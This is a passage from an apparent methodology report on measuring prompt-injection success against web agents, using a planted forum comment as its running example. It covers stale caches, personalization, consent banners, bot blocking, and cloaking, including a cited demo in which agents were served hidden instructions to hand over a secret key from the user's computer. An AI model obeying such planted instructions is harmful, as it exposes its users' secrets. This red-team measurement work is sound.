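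Training on one version made an agent more sensitive to later changes. After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B completed 23.0% of the goals on that version, but its score fell with each later version, to 9.7% on version 5. Without any training, it completed 18.8% on version 5. After training on versions 1 to 5, it completed 29.7% on version 6, which it had not seen, compared with 23.0% before training.

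These results also concern success on ordinary tasks. If they carry over to injection tests, a redesign could lower an agent's ASR simply because the agent gets lost before it reaches the thread. It could also distort a comparison between two agents, as unequal blocking does. If a new layout made the thread harder to find only for an agent working from screenshots, that agent would seem to have become safer than one working from HTML.

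The loss may be smaller for a strong agent over a test of a few weeks, because the models in these tests are far weaker than the leading commercial agents and a typical redesign changes much less than the move from the early web to the present one. An experimenter could check this by planting the same comment in all six versions and recording exposure and compliance separately.

### Old copies of a page

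So far the agent has read the page as it stood during the run, but search results can lag behind the page. A search engine answers from an index, a store of pages it has already visited, and it may not revisit the grinder thread for some time. Until it does, the new comment can't help the thread appear in a search. After a moderator deletes the comment, the index may still hold its text, and a search result may show part of it.

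AI search tools, which look up web pages to answer a user's question, can add a second delay by keeping copies of the pages they fetch. Chen and colleagues measured this between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They put pages with unguessable codes on two of their own web servers, asked each tool about them, then changed a page and asked again. They could tell from the code in the answer which version the tool had used, and from the server's log whether it had fetched the page again.

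Every 45 minutes for about three days, they also asked the services for public numbers that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a cryptocurrency's ledger. The number in each answer shows how out of date the answer is.

| Service | Outdated answers after a page changed | Typical lag on public numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | for about 30 minutes | about 1 hour |
| xAI | for a day or more | about 8 hours |
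| Anthropic | for a day or more | about 11 hours |
| Google | not tested | almost none |

When Chen and colleagues asked questions about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies of the page that were more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old version.

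An agent may therefore miss an injection that is already posted or receive one that has been deleted. Suppose a tool replaces its copy of the grinder thread once a day, and the planted comment stays up for six hours. There is a 25% chance that the tool makes its new copy in that time. If it does, every agent that uses the copy gets the comment for the next 24 hours, mostly after the deletion. If it doesn't, no agent gets the comment. The average exposure is six hours, the same as if agents read the live page, but a researcher who tests only while the comment is public would often record no exposure.

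This also breaks an assumption in the formula for end-to-end ASR, which multiplies by the survival factor because it takes for granted that no attack succeeds once the text is gone. With stored copies, the calculation needs a second term:

End-to-end ASR = P(S) × P(success | S) + P(not S) × P(success | not S)

If 30% of runs start after the deletion and one in ten of those succeeds from an old copy, the second term adds three percentage points.

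The researcher may not control which copy of a page the agent gets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used pages that they had fetched for one account to answer questions from another. So if a stranger asks about the thread at 9:00, the service can store it without the comment that the researcher posts at 9:05. All the researcher's runs that day may then use the stranger's copy, and a hundred failures would all come from one stored page that lacked the comment. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between users in every trial, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

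The services can also store failures, which affects access (A). If the forum is briefly down during the first run, later runs may still fail after it has recovered. Anthropic's tool never retried a repaired page during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's tool retried after about 25 minutes, but even after it had fetched the working page, 70% of its answers still reported the old error. xAI's tool detected most repairs quickly, but not when the original error was that the page didn't exist.

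These measurements cover search tools and chat apps, and Chen and colleagues planted harmless codes in their pages rather than instructions. A browser agent that loads the thread itself normally gets the current page, so the delays affect it only when it searches or reads through one of these tools. The figures may also soon be out of date. In mid-October, Anthropic's tool began fetching a page again for every question if the site had marked it as not to be stored, at least on the researchers' own servers. Of the services tested, only Anthropic's service reports when it fetched a page, and only through its API, where a researcher can use that time to check whether the copy is older than the comment.

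## Pages that differ from one visitor to the next

Two visitors who open the grinder thread at the same second may get different pages. One has an account, and the forum sorts the comments to suit her. The other is in Germany and sees a consent banner over the thread and a different advertisement beside it. Most of these differences affect the version factor (V).

How much this harms a test depends on how the site decides which version each visitor gets. Foerderer (2023), in *Should we trust web scraped data?*, distinguishes random error, which averages out over many observations, from systematic error, which doesn't, because some items are more likely to be collected than others. If the forum chooses effectively at random on each visit, exposure becomes noisier, and more runs reduce the noise. Random selection also lowers average exposure, but equally for every agent. If the forum chooses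 based on the visitor's account, location or software, exposure is biased, and more runs from the same setup only measure that setup's exposure more precisely.

### How much identical visits differ

The natural baseline is how much a page differs between two visits by the same kind of visitor. In *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023) visited about 25,000 sites from Germany with five Firefox configurations, two of them identical, starting all five on each site at the same time. They compared the scripts, images, frames and other elements fetched by the 200,798 pages that all five had loaded. Of these elements, 52% appeared in all five visits and 24% in only one.

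The two identical configurations also got different pages. For elements that the page fetched directly or within a few steps, the average similarity was 0.92, where 1 means that both visits fetched the same set. For elements fetched through longer chains of other elements, the average was 0.75.

Most of the instability came from outside companies. Elements the site supplied directly appeared in an average of 4.5 of the five visits, compared with 3.9 for elements from outside companies and 3.3 for outside elements deeper in the loading chain. Outside companies supplied 90% of the elements that appeared only once, and advertising networks were the leading source.

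An injection in a rotating advertisement would reach some visits and miss others. If the choice of advertisement is random, this adds noise to the test results. But advertisers also choose by location and browsing history, so a research browser with an empty history may consistently get different advertisements from a shopper who has spent a week reading about coffee, which would bias the results.

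The text of a forum thread usually comes from the forum itself, so it should be steadier. Demir and colleagues can't confirm this because they compared the addresses of elements rather than their contents, so a thread with its comments in a different order would count as the same page.

A total can also stay nearly constant while the individual items change. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) repeated a crawl of the same pages after seven days and found about 95% as many trackers, the outside services that record people's browsing. That total doesn't show whether they were the same trackers, and a test with one planted comment depends on an individual item.

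### Site experiments

Many sites run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some visitors a new design or ranking and compare their behavior with that of visitors who get the old one. Suppose the forum gives half its visitors a layout that collapses comments without votes. If it picks the layout at random on each visit, the planted comment will be hidden in about half the runs, which adds noise to the results.

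But sites often store the assignment, for instance in a cookie (a small file that the browser saves and sends back), to keep a visitor's layout the same from one click to the next. A researcher who uses one browser profile for 100 runs therefore samples the layout only once, and the comment is folded away in every run or in none. Two agents with separate profiles have a 50% chance of getting different layouts for the whole test. The results would then look as if the forum had chosen the layout based on the agent.

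Using a fresh browser profile for each run makes differences in what a site shows random rather than systematic, at least for logged-out visitors. It also removes the browsing history that a real user's agent might have, which makes the test less realistic.

Scripts on a page make some random choices in the browser. *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019) dealt with these by replacing the browser's random number function with a predictable one, but this doesn't affect choices that the site's server makes before it sends the page. Outsiders also can't easily tell when a site is running an experiment. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (Mughal, Bilal and Fatima, 2026) mentions A/B testing as a possible reason for odd traffic on the 18 popular sites it recorded, but doesn't measure the effect.

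### Accounts, language and location

Sites can personalize pages using a visitor's account or history, such as the members she follows or the products she has bought. They can also adapt pages for a first-time visitor, because each request includes technical details such as the browser's name and preferred language, and the network address gives a rough location. All of these methods produce a bias, because the same visitor tends to get the same treatment every time.

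Foerderer measured how much such details change search results on one video platform. The reference program presented itself as a Chrome browser set to English in Los Angeles. Five other programs each differed from it in one detail, and all six searched for the same common terms at the same time.

| Change from the reference | Share of the reference's videos also found |
|---|---|
| Safari instead of Chrome | 70.3% |
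| Spanish instead of English | 73.7% |
| New York, Houston or Miami instead of Los Angeles | 61.8% to 69.2% |

The Safari program also got shorter videos with fewer views than the reference did. If a forum's search works similarly, a new thread with few readers might appear for one agent but not another, which would lower the second agent's access (A) before it read anything.

But the experiment has no second program identical to the reference. Two identical programs might have shared only 90% of their results, or only 75%. If it were 75%, most of the apparent personalization would be noise.

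A forum that automatically translates comments would change the injection's wording, and an agent might obey the English version but ignore the German one.

In *Variations in Tracking in Relation to Geographic Location*, Fruchter, Miao and colleagues (2015) used servers in the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan to visit each country's 250 most popular sites. Pages made the most requests to outside companies in the American visits and the fewest in the Japanese ones. Because each country had its own list of sites, this comparison mixes the visitor's location with the choice of site. After also comparing results for a list of globally popular sites, the researchers concluded that the site's country matters more than the visitor's. This suggests that the visitor's location may matter less in a test on a single forum, but the study counted trackers and predates the European privacy rules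 of 2018.

The type of connection can matter as well as the place. Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, opened the front pages of 25,000 popular sites from a home, a university and a commercial cloud service. From each, they used two browsers, an ordinary automated one and one that looked more like a person's. They started all six visits to a site almost simultaneously. They ran the whole crawl three times and kept only the outside domains that appeared in all three.

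With the more human-looking browser, 94.8% of these domains received roughly the same number of requests from the home and cloud connections. Another 3.5% received clearly more from the home connection, and 1.8% clearly more from the cloud. The cloud server was 375 km from the other two, so local advertising might explain some of the difference. Jueckstock and colleagues point out that local advertising should favor both places about equally, but nearly twice as many domains received clearly more requests from the home connection. Some sites or advertisers therefore probably respond to the cloud connection itself. A researcher who runs agents in a data center may get different pages than a user whose agent runs on a laptop at home.

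### Consent banners

Many sites, especially in Europe, ask first-time visitors to accept a privacy policy, and some cover most of the page with a banner until the visitor accepts. An agent that reads the page's HTML may receive the grinder thread behind the banner, while one that works from screenshots sees only the banner and must dismiss it to see the thread. For the screenshot agent, the loss occurs at exposure (R). If the site doesn't send the comments until the visitor accepts, the loss occurs at the version step and affects both agents.

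*The Internet with Privacy Policies* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2022) describes a crawler that loads a page, clicks the button that accepts the policy in the privacy banner, and loads the page again. It got past about 90% of banners. After acceptance, some sites contacted up to 70 more trackers, and pages with many trackers and advertisements took two or three times as long to load. A slow page might use up an agent's time limit before the comments appear.

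Ignoring the cookie banners can distort research results. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier study in which automated visits found over 10% fewer outside companies on websites after the 2018 rules took effect. Data from 15 real users in the same study showed no significant long-term fall in cookies from such companies. The automated visitor never clicked "accept", so it may have missed what most people received after clicking it.

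The banner biases injection tests because it appears on every first visit from certain countries and rarely or never from others, and because agents deal with it differently. Jha and colleagues measured trackers and loading times but not how often a banner hides a page's text, so the size of the bias is unknown.

### Cloaking by an attacker

Cloaking means deliberately serving automated visitors a different page from the one people get. This biases exposure to injections in a direction that depends on who is cloaking. An attacker can show an injection only to agents, while a site can show agents less content than it shows people.

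A site has to recognize AI agents before it can show them a different page from the one people see. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded visits to a test website by six kinds of AI agent, by ordinary crawlers and by people, and trained a program that told the three groups apart with 100% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower on a public site, where traffic is more varied, but an attacker doesn't need to recognize every agent.

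In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) demonstrated the attack on a small internal website. People who opened the site saw ordinary technical documentation. Agents got a page containing instructions to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's computer. Zychlinski tried the attack on Cursor, a coding assistant, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that it succeeded in all cases.

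The paper doesn't give the number of trials or include a comparison in which everyone could see the malicious page, so it can't show that agents comply more often with a cloaked injection. Cloaking more clearly helps the attacker by keeping people from seeing the text and reporting it, which raises survival (S). It requires control of the site's server, though, so someone who can only post a comment in the grinder thread can't use it. Site operators, who have that control, had put up most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

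A researcher who checks such a site by hand sees a clean page, which is why Khodayari and colleagues couldn't be sure that every missing injection was gone. In a test with live agents, mistaking a cloaked page for a clean one can also change the ASR. Suppose an agent reads a cloaked injection in 50 runs and obeys it in 20. If the researcher opens the page by hand after each run, finds no injection and records no exposure, the data will contain 20 unexplained bad actions and no exposures to divide them by. The researcher may even conclude that the agent misbehaved without an injection.

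### Reduced pages for agents

A site might also send recognized agents a short version of the thread without comments, perhaps to save capacity or to keep other companies from copying its content. People would still see the planted comment, and so would a researcher checking by hand, but the agent would never receive it. Counting these runs as exposures would make the conditional ASR too low. (The challenge pages of bot defenses have a similar effect, and the next section covers them.)

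The evidence on how often sites do this is mixed. When Jueckstock and colleagues compared their two browsers on the home connection, about 19% of advertising and tracking domains received clearly different numbers of requests from each. They believe that bot detection explains much of this. But 8.9% of the domains received more requests from the obviously automated browser, and 9.8% received more from the other. If advertisers were only withholding content from bots, most of the differing domains should have received fewer requests from the automated browser. The researchers suggest, as a partial explanation, that when some companies turn a bot away, less careful ones take their place.

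In *UA-Radar*, Intumwayase and Laperdrix (2023) found much less difference. They visited 270,048 pages with three browsers, once with the browser's usual name and once with the word "None" in its place. The pages were similar in every case before any scripts ran, but 8.4% differed afterwards, mainly because of scripts for advertising, bot detection and content delivery. To separate these differences from ordinary variation, they made every visit twice and compared only what both copies had in common.

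This seems to conflict with what happened on the video platform, where changing the browser's name removed 30% of the results. The two findings are compatible if the platform's results vary from visit to visit anyway, since Intumwayase and Laperdrix would have discarded whatever varied. They would also have discarded a planted comment that appeared on one visit but not the next. Their result is good evidence that sites rarely react to a browser's declared name alone. But because they set the browser to hide that it was automated, the result offers little evidence of how sites treat a visitor they recognize as an agent.

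Zeber (2020) compared automated crawls with 30 million site visits by 50,000 users. According to Jueckstock and colleagues, the mismatches were sometimes dramatic, but it remained unclear how many came from sites that deliberately treat crawlers differently. A real user's account, history or accepted privacy policies can also change a page.

### Two agents in the same thread

Suppose a researcher gives two agents the same task, to find a good grinder under $100, and both open the same forum thread. Agent A is logged in as a member, so it sees the newest comments first. Agent B is logged out and sees the highest-rated comments first. The planted comment is new and has no votes. After 100 runs each, the attack has succeeded 20 times against A and 10 times against B, so A looks twice as easy to attack.

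If the researcher didn't record what each agent received, A may have read the comment in anywhere from 20 to 100 runs. Its conditional ASR could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 10% to 100%. Either agent could be more susceptible, and more runs wouldn't show which.

Now suppose the researcher did keep a record:

| | Agent A, logged in | Agent B, logged out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 |
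| Runs with the comment in the agent's input | 80 | 20 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 10 |
| End-to-end ASR | 20% | 10% |
| Conditional ASR | 25% | 50% |

When the agents read the comment, B obeyed it twice as often as A. B saw the comment only 20 times, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but there is no longer any reason to call B safer.

Even the conditional rates aren't a fair comparison of the agents. A found the planted comment at the top of the thread, among other new ones. B found it only after reading past the highest-rated comments, one of which might have warned about suspicious links. B's 20 exposures also come only from runs in which it kept reading, perhaps because it hadn't yet found a grinder it liked, and that may have made it more open to another suggestion. Testers therefore need to record the whole page in the order the agent received it,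 rather than only noting that the comment was present.

The researcher could also run each agent logged in for half of its runs and logged out for the other half. If exposure depends on login state and not on the agent, the sorting explains the difference. To estimate how often the attack would work in practice, the researcher should use whichever login state is normal for the agent's users.

Foerderer advises researchers to report the browser, language and location they used, so that others can repeat the setup. Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies*, found that published papers often leave out essential parts of the setup. They crawled 4.5 million pages with 24 setups and found that slight differences between setups change the results. Reporting the login state would also help, but researchers would still need a record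 of the page, because identical setups can receive different pages.

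## CAPTCHAs and bot blocking

A forum that recognizes an agent as a bot may not serve it the grinder thread, which lowers the access factor (A) in the formula for end-to-end ASR. Many sites can block agents in the same way, because a few large companies deliver pages for much of the web and also offer bot detection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare, one of these companies, in May 2026.

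### How sites recognize bots and respond

Some bots identify themselves in the software name sent with each request, as OpenAI's training crawler does with GPTBot. A site can also check whether the visitor's network address belongs to a data center or has a record of suspicious traffic. Once a page opens, scripts can read the browser's properties, such as its screen size and fonts, and look for combinations that are rare in ordinary browsers. The site can also track behavior such as mouse movements and scrolling.

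A site receives an agent's declared name and IP address before it sends anything back. It collects evidence from scripts and behavior only as the visit continues, so it may let an agent load the front page and then block it two pages later.

A site can respond to a suspected bot by refusing the request with an error code, such as 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests"), or by setting a challenge. The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some versions show a puzzle, while others show only a checkbox or run unseen in the background. Another challenge makes the browser do a calculation before the page opens, which barely delays a single visitor but slows down a bot that opens thousands of pages. Fayolle and colleagues also mention Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages designed to waste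 their time.

A hard block openly refuses the request, and any test that records error codes will show it. A soft block returns a page that loads but contains a challenge, an empty shell or substitute content. If an agent received a decoy page of fluent text, its log would look like that of an ordinary visit, except that the planted comment would be missing.

### Refusals on front pages

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) provides the broadest recent count of hard blocks. Between February 27 and March 2, 2026, the researchers opened the front pages of 10,000 popular sites from a data center in Nuremberg. They visited each site with automated versions of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, running each browser both with and without a visible window. They counted a visit as a refusal if the site returned error code 403, 429 or 503 ("service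 unavailable"). They call these responses soft blocks, but most are hard blocks in the sense used here.

| Browser | Page loaded | Site refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, no window | 55.5% | 15.2% |
| Chromium, visible window | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| Firefox, no window | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Firefox, visible window | 64.6% | 6.8% |

Most of the remaining visits failed before the site responded, for example because the address did not lead to a server. Excluding these failures raises the refusal rates to about 21% for Chromium run without a window and 9% to 10% for the other three browsers.

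A site can return a 403 code for reasons other than bot detection. Of the 1,554 sites that refused at least one browser, 59% returned text typical of a known bot-detection product. Another 23% refused some browsers and admitted others, whereas a broken server or a restriction on German visitors would probably have refused them all. Gundelach and colleagues therefore attribute 82% of the blocks to bot detection. The other 18% refused every browser they responded to. Some of those sites may refuse all traffic from data centers, which also keeps bots out, so the true share could be higher.

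Headless Chromium, which runs without a window, identifies itself as headless in its requests. In a follow-up experiment, Gundelach and colleagues attributed 75% of the refusals that only this browser received to that label alone. Intumwayase and Laperdrix found that sites rarely react to a browser that withholds its usual name, so a missing name seems to matter much less than one that signals automation.

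Blocking depended far more on the company that delivered a site's pages than on the site's popularity, which had almost no effect. The table shows the share of each company's sites that refused at least one of the four browsers.

| Delivery company | Sites in the sample | Refused at least one browser |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
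| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default, even on its free plan, while Amazon's customers must opt in and pay for it. Two coffee forums of the same size could therefore treat the same agent very differently because their owners picked different content delivery networks. A researcher who runs half of a test on each forum should check which network each one uses before attributing a difference in results to the forums' users or moderators.

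Some refusals are hard to identify as bot blocking. Of the 110 Akamai sites that refused a browser, 103 sent a response with no sign of a bot-detection product. In a log, such a response looks like an ordinary server error, so a researcher might discard the run as a technical fault.

Many sites also look for bots without turning them away. Of the sites that Gundelach and colleagues could examine, 46% had scripts that checked for traces only automated browsers leave. Some of these sites may use the results only for their statistics. But a site with these scripts could start blocking bots by changing a setting, so an agent that got in during March might be blocked in April.

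Researchers seldom report bot blocking. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from 2020 to 2025 that relied on automated visits to websites. They found that 83% didn't discuss blocking and only 5% gave a blocking rate.

### Refusals after the front page

An agent carrying out a task rarely stops at a site's front page. *Beyond the Landing Page* followed automated visitors deeper into 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. It compared four conventional crawlers, which open a site's links in a fixed order, with two AI agents, which choose where to go. Each agent ran over two kinds of network connection, making eight setups in all. The study counted a page as refused if it returned a 403 or 429 code.

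On front pages, sites refused the conventional crawlers and the agents about equally often, 6.0% to 8.1% of the time for the crawlers and 5.3% to 8.1% for the agents. These rates are close to the 7% that Gundelach and colleagues found for browsers with a visible window.

Among sites where each crawler recorded at least six pages, the refusal rate for the Chromium crawler rose from 0.2% on the front page to 10.4% on the next five. The front-page rate is so low because a crawler that is turned away at the start rarely gets to record six pages. Refusals rose by 4.9 percentage points for the Firefox crawler and fell slightly for the two agents.

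The difference was largest on pages delivered by Cloudflare. The Chromium crawler was refused access to 21.6% of internal pages there, compared with 4.3% of other internal pages. The agents were refused access to only 0.5% to 1.0% of the Cloudflare pages.

Loading the forum's front page therefore doesn't show that an agent in an injection test can reach the thread. A researcher who checks the thread with an ordinary crawler could also wrongly conclude that the agent can't reach it, because the site might block the crawler from a page that the agent could open.

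The researchers also recruited 26 people to browse some of the same sites as the agents. On internal pages that both groups visited, sites refused the people at most 0.4% of the time and never refused the agents. On front pages that both groups visited, sites refused the people 3.0% of the time and the agents 3.5%. Sites occasionally refuse human visitors too, so a refused run doesn't always mean that the site detected a bot.

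### Why agents can get in where crawlers fail

The experiments in *Beyond the Landing Page* suggest that the agents got in because of the software that controlled their browsers, rather than because they browsed more like people. The crawlers with the largest rise in refusals used an unmodified version of Playwright, a common program for automating browsers, while the agents controlled their browsers in other ways. Changing only the control program in the Chromium crawler, which used no AI, reduced the rise from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8. Changing how the crawler moved between pages left the rise almost the same, at 9.8.

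The researchers found hidden traces of bot-challenge software on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages, compared with 2% to 11% of the conventional crawlers' pages. The agents usually got the page anyway. A tester who counted every trace as a block would conclude that the agents faced more blocking than the crawlers, when they faced less.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots. They built a website with pages for booking flights, shopping and reading a forum, turned on both controls, and sent seven agents to do tasks there: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern.

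Only Manus failed to get through. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognized it because it identifies itself, since it appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. Claude for Chrome and Comet ran in browsers on the researchers' own computers, which did not send the blocked requests.

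A determined site could probably still detect many of the agents that Cloudflare's free controls admitted. Wang and colleagues trained a program on how agents and people type, scroll and move the mouse, and it told all seven agents apart from people and from one another almost perfectly. It did considerably worse on kinds of tasks that were not in its training data, unless it could also use the browser's properties. It also had to choose only among the seven agents and a group of students, which is easier than sorting the traffic of a public site.

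These studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between types of visitor. Cloudflare's sites often refuse automated browsers that announce themselves or leave traces of common automation software. Many consumer agents run in an ordinary browser on the user's computer and do neither. Using Cloudflare's 37% in the formula would therefore probably greatly overstate the loss for such an agent. But although agents are rarely blocked on average, some sites block them almost every time, as live benchmarks have shown.

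### Blocked tasks in benchmarks

For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues tested small web agents in October 2026 on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two of the live benchmarks from the discussion of drift. Before comparing agents, they removed the tasks that no agent could complete when run from their network. They ran one agent on both the full and reduced sets, which shows how the exclusions affected its results.

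On WebVoyager, the agent's score rose from 60.3% of 643 tasks to 69.2% of 536. The 107 missing tasks had three different problems:

| Reason for removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Earlier researchers had listed the task as impossible | 48 |
| The website blocked the agent | 43 |
| The task's wording was out of date | 16 |

All 43 blocked tasks were on one website, Cambridge Dictionary, where a Cloudflare check appeared on nearly every visit. In two full runs, 93% of the 86 attempts there ended with the agent reporting the check. On each of the other 14 sites, at most 2.4% of attempts ended that way.

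Blocking explains roughly half of the rise of nine percentage points, and the impossible and outdated tasks explain the rest. The original score corresponds to about 388 completed tasks. If the researchers had removed only the 43 dictionary tasks, of which the agent can have completed about six at most, the agent's score would have been around 64%. Separating the causes matters because their remedies differ. Rewriting a date can repair an outdated task, but a blocked task may work unchanged on another network or in another month.

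On Online-Mind2Web, the researchers excluded a site if at least half of the attempts there ended at a bot check or an access refusal. The rule removed nine sites (20 tasks in total), including Google Shopping, Target and Drugs.com. As a result, the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Xue and colleagues had already left out strongly protected sites when they built the benchmark, so few blocked tasks remained.

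These nine sites also did not block every attempt. Of 40 attempts, 31 ended at a gate, and the scores imply that the agent completed four of the 20 tasks. Even if it had failed all 20, its score on the full set would have been 24.3%, less than two points below its score on the rest. Blocking lowers a weak agent's score only slightly because the agent would have failed most of the blocked tasks anyway. An agent that completes 90% of the tasks it can reach would lose six points if the same 20 tasks were blocked.

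Other researchers have excluded different sites. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which ran its experiments in May 2026, left out WebVoyager's tasks on Google, GitHub and Allrecipes because those sites required human verification. Five months later, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had almost no trouble on these sites and excluded Cambridge Dictionary instead. The two teams' agents, networks and test dates all differed, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. *PRO-CUA* warns that its exclusions reflect the sites as they were in May.

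Websites also start blocking agents in benchmarks that previously worked. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that some websites in OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a whole computer, had recently adopted more aggressive bot detection. The study excludes one task because TripAdvisor blocked it.

A large test may cause some of its own blocking. Pham-Dinh and colleagues observed that bot checks became more frequent as the number of requests from one address increased. If an injection test runs hundreds of times on the same forum, the later runs may face more checks than the early ones, and more than an agent working for one shopper would.

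Testers also need to tell a blocked agent from one that failed on its own. *FocusMem* (2026) gives this job to a language model, which reads the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots that followed them. The model returns either "OK" or one of seven kinds of obstacle that the site imposed, such as a human-verification challenge or a login wall. It must also name the step and quote the words on the screen. A dialog that the agent opened itself doesn't count as an obstacle.

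The step number would be especially useful in an injection test. A challenge at step 3, before the agent opens the grinder thread, prevents exposure, while one at step 9, after the agent has read the planted comment, can only stop it from finishing the attacker's task. In runs of more than 12 steps, however, the model receives only a sample of the steps, so it may miss a brief challenge in the middle.

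### Pages that load without their content

A web server normally answers a successful request with the status code 200. Many programs treat this code as confirmation that the page arrived, but it may accompany a challenge, an empty shell or an error message. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often this happens.

Between October 19 and 21, 2026, he fetched 7,293 web pages with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. The servers refused 21.5% of the requests and returned a 200 code for 60.2%. Of the pages with a 200 code, 20.9% lacked the main content or more than half of the text and figures that a full browser received. So about one request in eight failed without an error code, and fewer than half produced a usable page.

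The 20.9% is approximate because a language model assigned most of the labels. Zhang had a second language model review a sample from a part of the data where the first had put the rate at 25.5%. The review lowered that estimate to 20.0%, with an error range of 13% to 28%. A human who checked some of the reviewed pages without seeing the labels initially agreed on 47 of 57.

The failure rate also depends on the kind of page. It was 9.8% for pages that websites list for AI systems, partly because Zhang chose links already known to work, and 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites. It was 23.2% for pages that AI systems had cited as sources for claims that experts then checked. About a third of the failures in that last group were challenges or block pages, and four hosts of documents and scholarly articles accounted for two thirds of those challenges and block pages.

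Bot blocking causes only a minority of silent failures overall. The simple program received 4,560 responses with a 200 code, including some for addresses that Zhang had invented as a test. They contained the following:

| What the response held | Number |
|---|---|
| The page's content | 3,575 |
| A shell without the main content | 354 |
| An error message or a different page | 341 |
| A challenge | 159 |
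| A notice denying access | 83 |
| A placeholder for an unused website | 27 |
| A consent banner and nothing else | 21 |

The shells are mostly pages that need scripts to fill in their text. A browser agent runs those scripts, and Zhang's browser obtained the content in 75% of such cases. The 20.9% figure therefore applies to agents that read the web through a simple download tool, and the rate for browser agents is probably lower. However, the browser got no usable content from 6.5% of the pages that the simple program received properly, for example because the page failed to load or the site blocked the browser.

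Partial pages can be even harder to notice. On 17.3% of the pages where both programs received real content, the simple one lost more than a tenth of it. The missing text may include the planted comment, even if the rest is enough to convey the gist of the discussion. The agent then never sees the comment, although the page counts as usable under Zhang's rule.

Silent failures can also make a deleted page look live. When Zhang requested invented addresses, 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 (success) code, often with their home page or an error message. If moderators delete the entire grinder thread, a program that checks only the status code may keep recording it as live.

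Zhang measured the effect of such errors while checking whether web pages still supported the claims that cited them. When he treated every 200 response as the real page, 21.9% of sources that had once supported a claim no longer seemed to support it. When he excluded the failed pages, the figure fell to 5.8%. A tester who mistakes a challenge page for the grinder thread makes a similar error and records an exposure that never happened.

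Zhang used three simple checks that together found 86% of the failures in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of good pages. The checks flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site had redirected the request to its home page, or if it resembled the page the site returned for a made-up address. Injection testers have an easier job because they know the exact wording of the planted comment and can search for it in the text the agent received.

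### Which bots sites want to exclude

Much of the public argument about AI bots concerns crawlers that collect text to train language models, with no user waiting for the page. Fayolle and colleagues distinguish these crawlers from tools that fetch a page to answer a user's question and from agents that browse and act for a user. A site may want to block the crawlers but admit the other two, so the number of sites that block "AI bots" is a poor estimate of the number that block browser agents.

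*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rules for crawlers became stricter. In July 2025, Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers unless a site permitted them, and introduced a system for sites to charge crawlers for each visit. Crawlers had been fetching many pages while sending websites few visitors in return. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching about 73,000 pages for every visitor that the company's products sent to a website.

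Sites can also use robots.txt, a public file that lists pages bots should avoid but doesn't itself block them. According to the research that Fayolle and colleagues review, many AI crawlers obey the file but agents often don't. A rule against AI bots may therefore not affect the agent in an injection test unless the researcher chooses to respect it.

Web Bot Auth, a newer approach, lets an agent prove its identity by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests, which is much harder to fake than a name. The site can then admit the agent, limit it or turn it away. Participation is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that might not take part. Signing could increase an agent's access on one site and reduce it on another, so the same agent might have different end-to-end ASRs depending on whether it signs.

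In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of sending the agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and of disguising it as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer.

Bandara and colleagues similarly argue that agents should inherit the access rights of the people they represent, and that sites should limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them all. In return, an agent would have to identify itself, the person it represents and its purpose. However, a site's operator may object to an agent even when they welcome the customer. Fayolle and colleagues mention the cost of the extra traffic and the advertising revenue lost when no person sees the page.

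If sites come to decide agent by agent which ones to admit, a researcher's own experimental agent will be a poor stand-in for a commercial one. A shop might admit an agent if it has an agreement with the agent's maker, but refuse an unknown agent that behaves identically. To estimate how often an injection on that shop's pages would reach real users, the researcher would have to test the agents those users run, with the identity those agents normally declare.

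## How these losses distort the measured success rate
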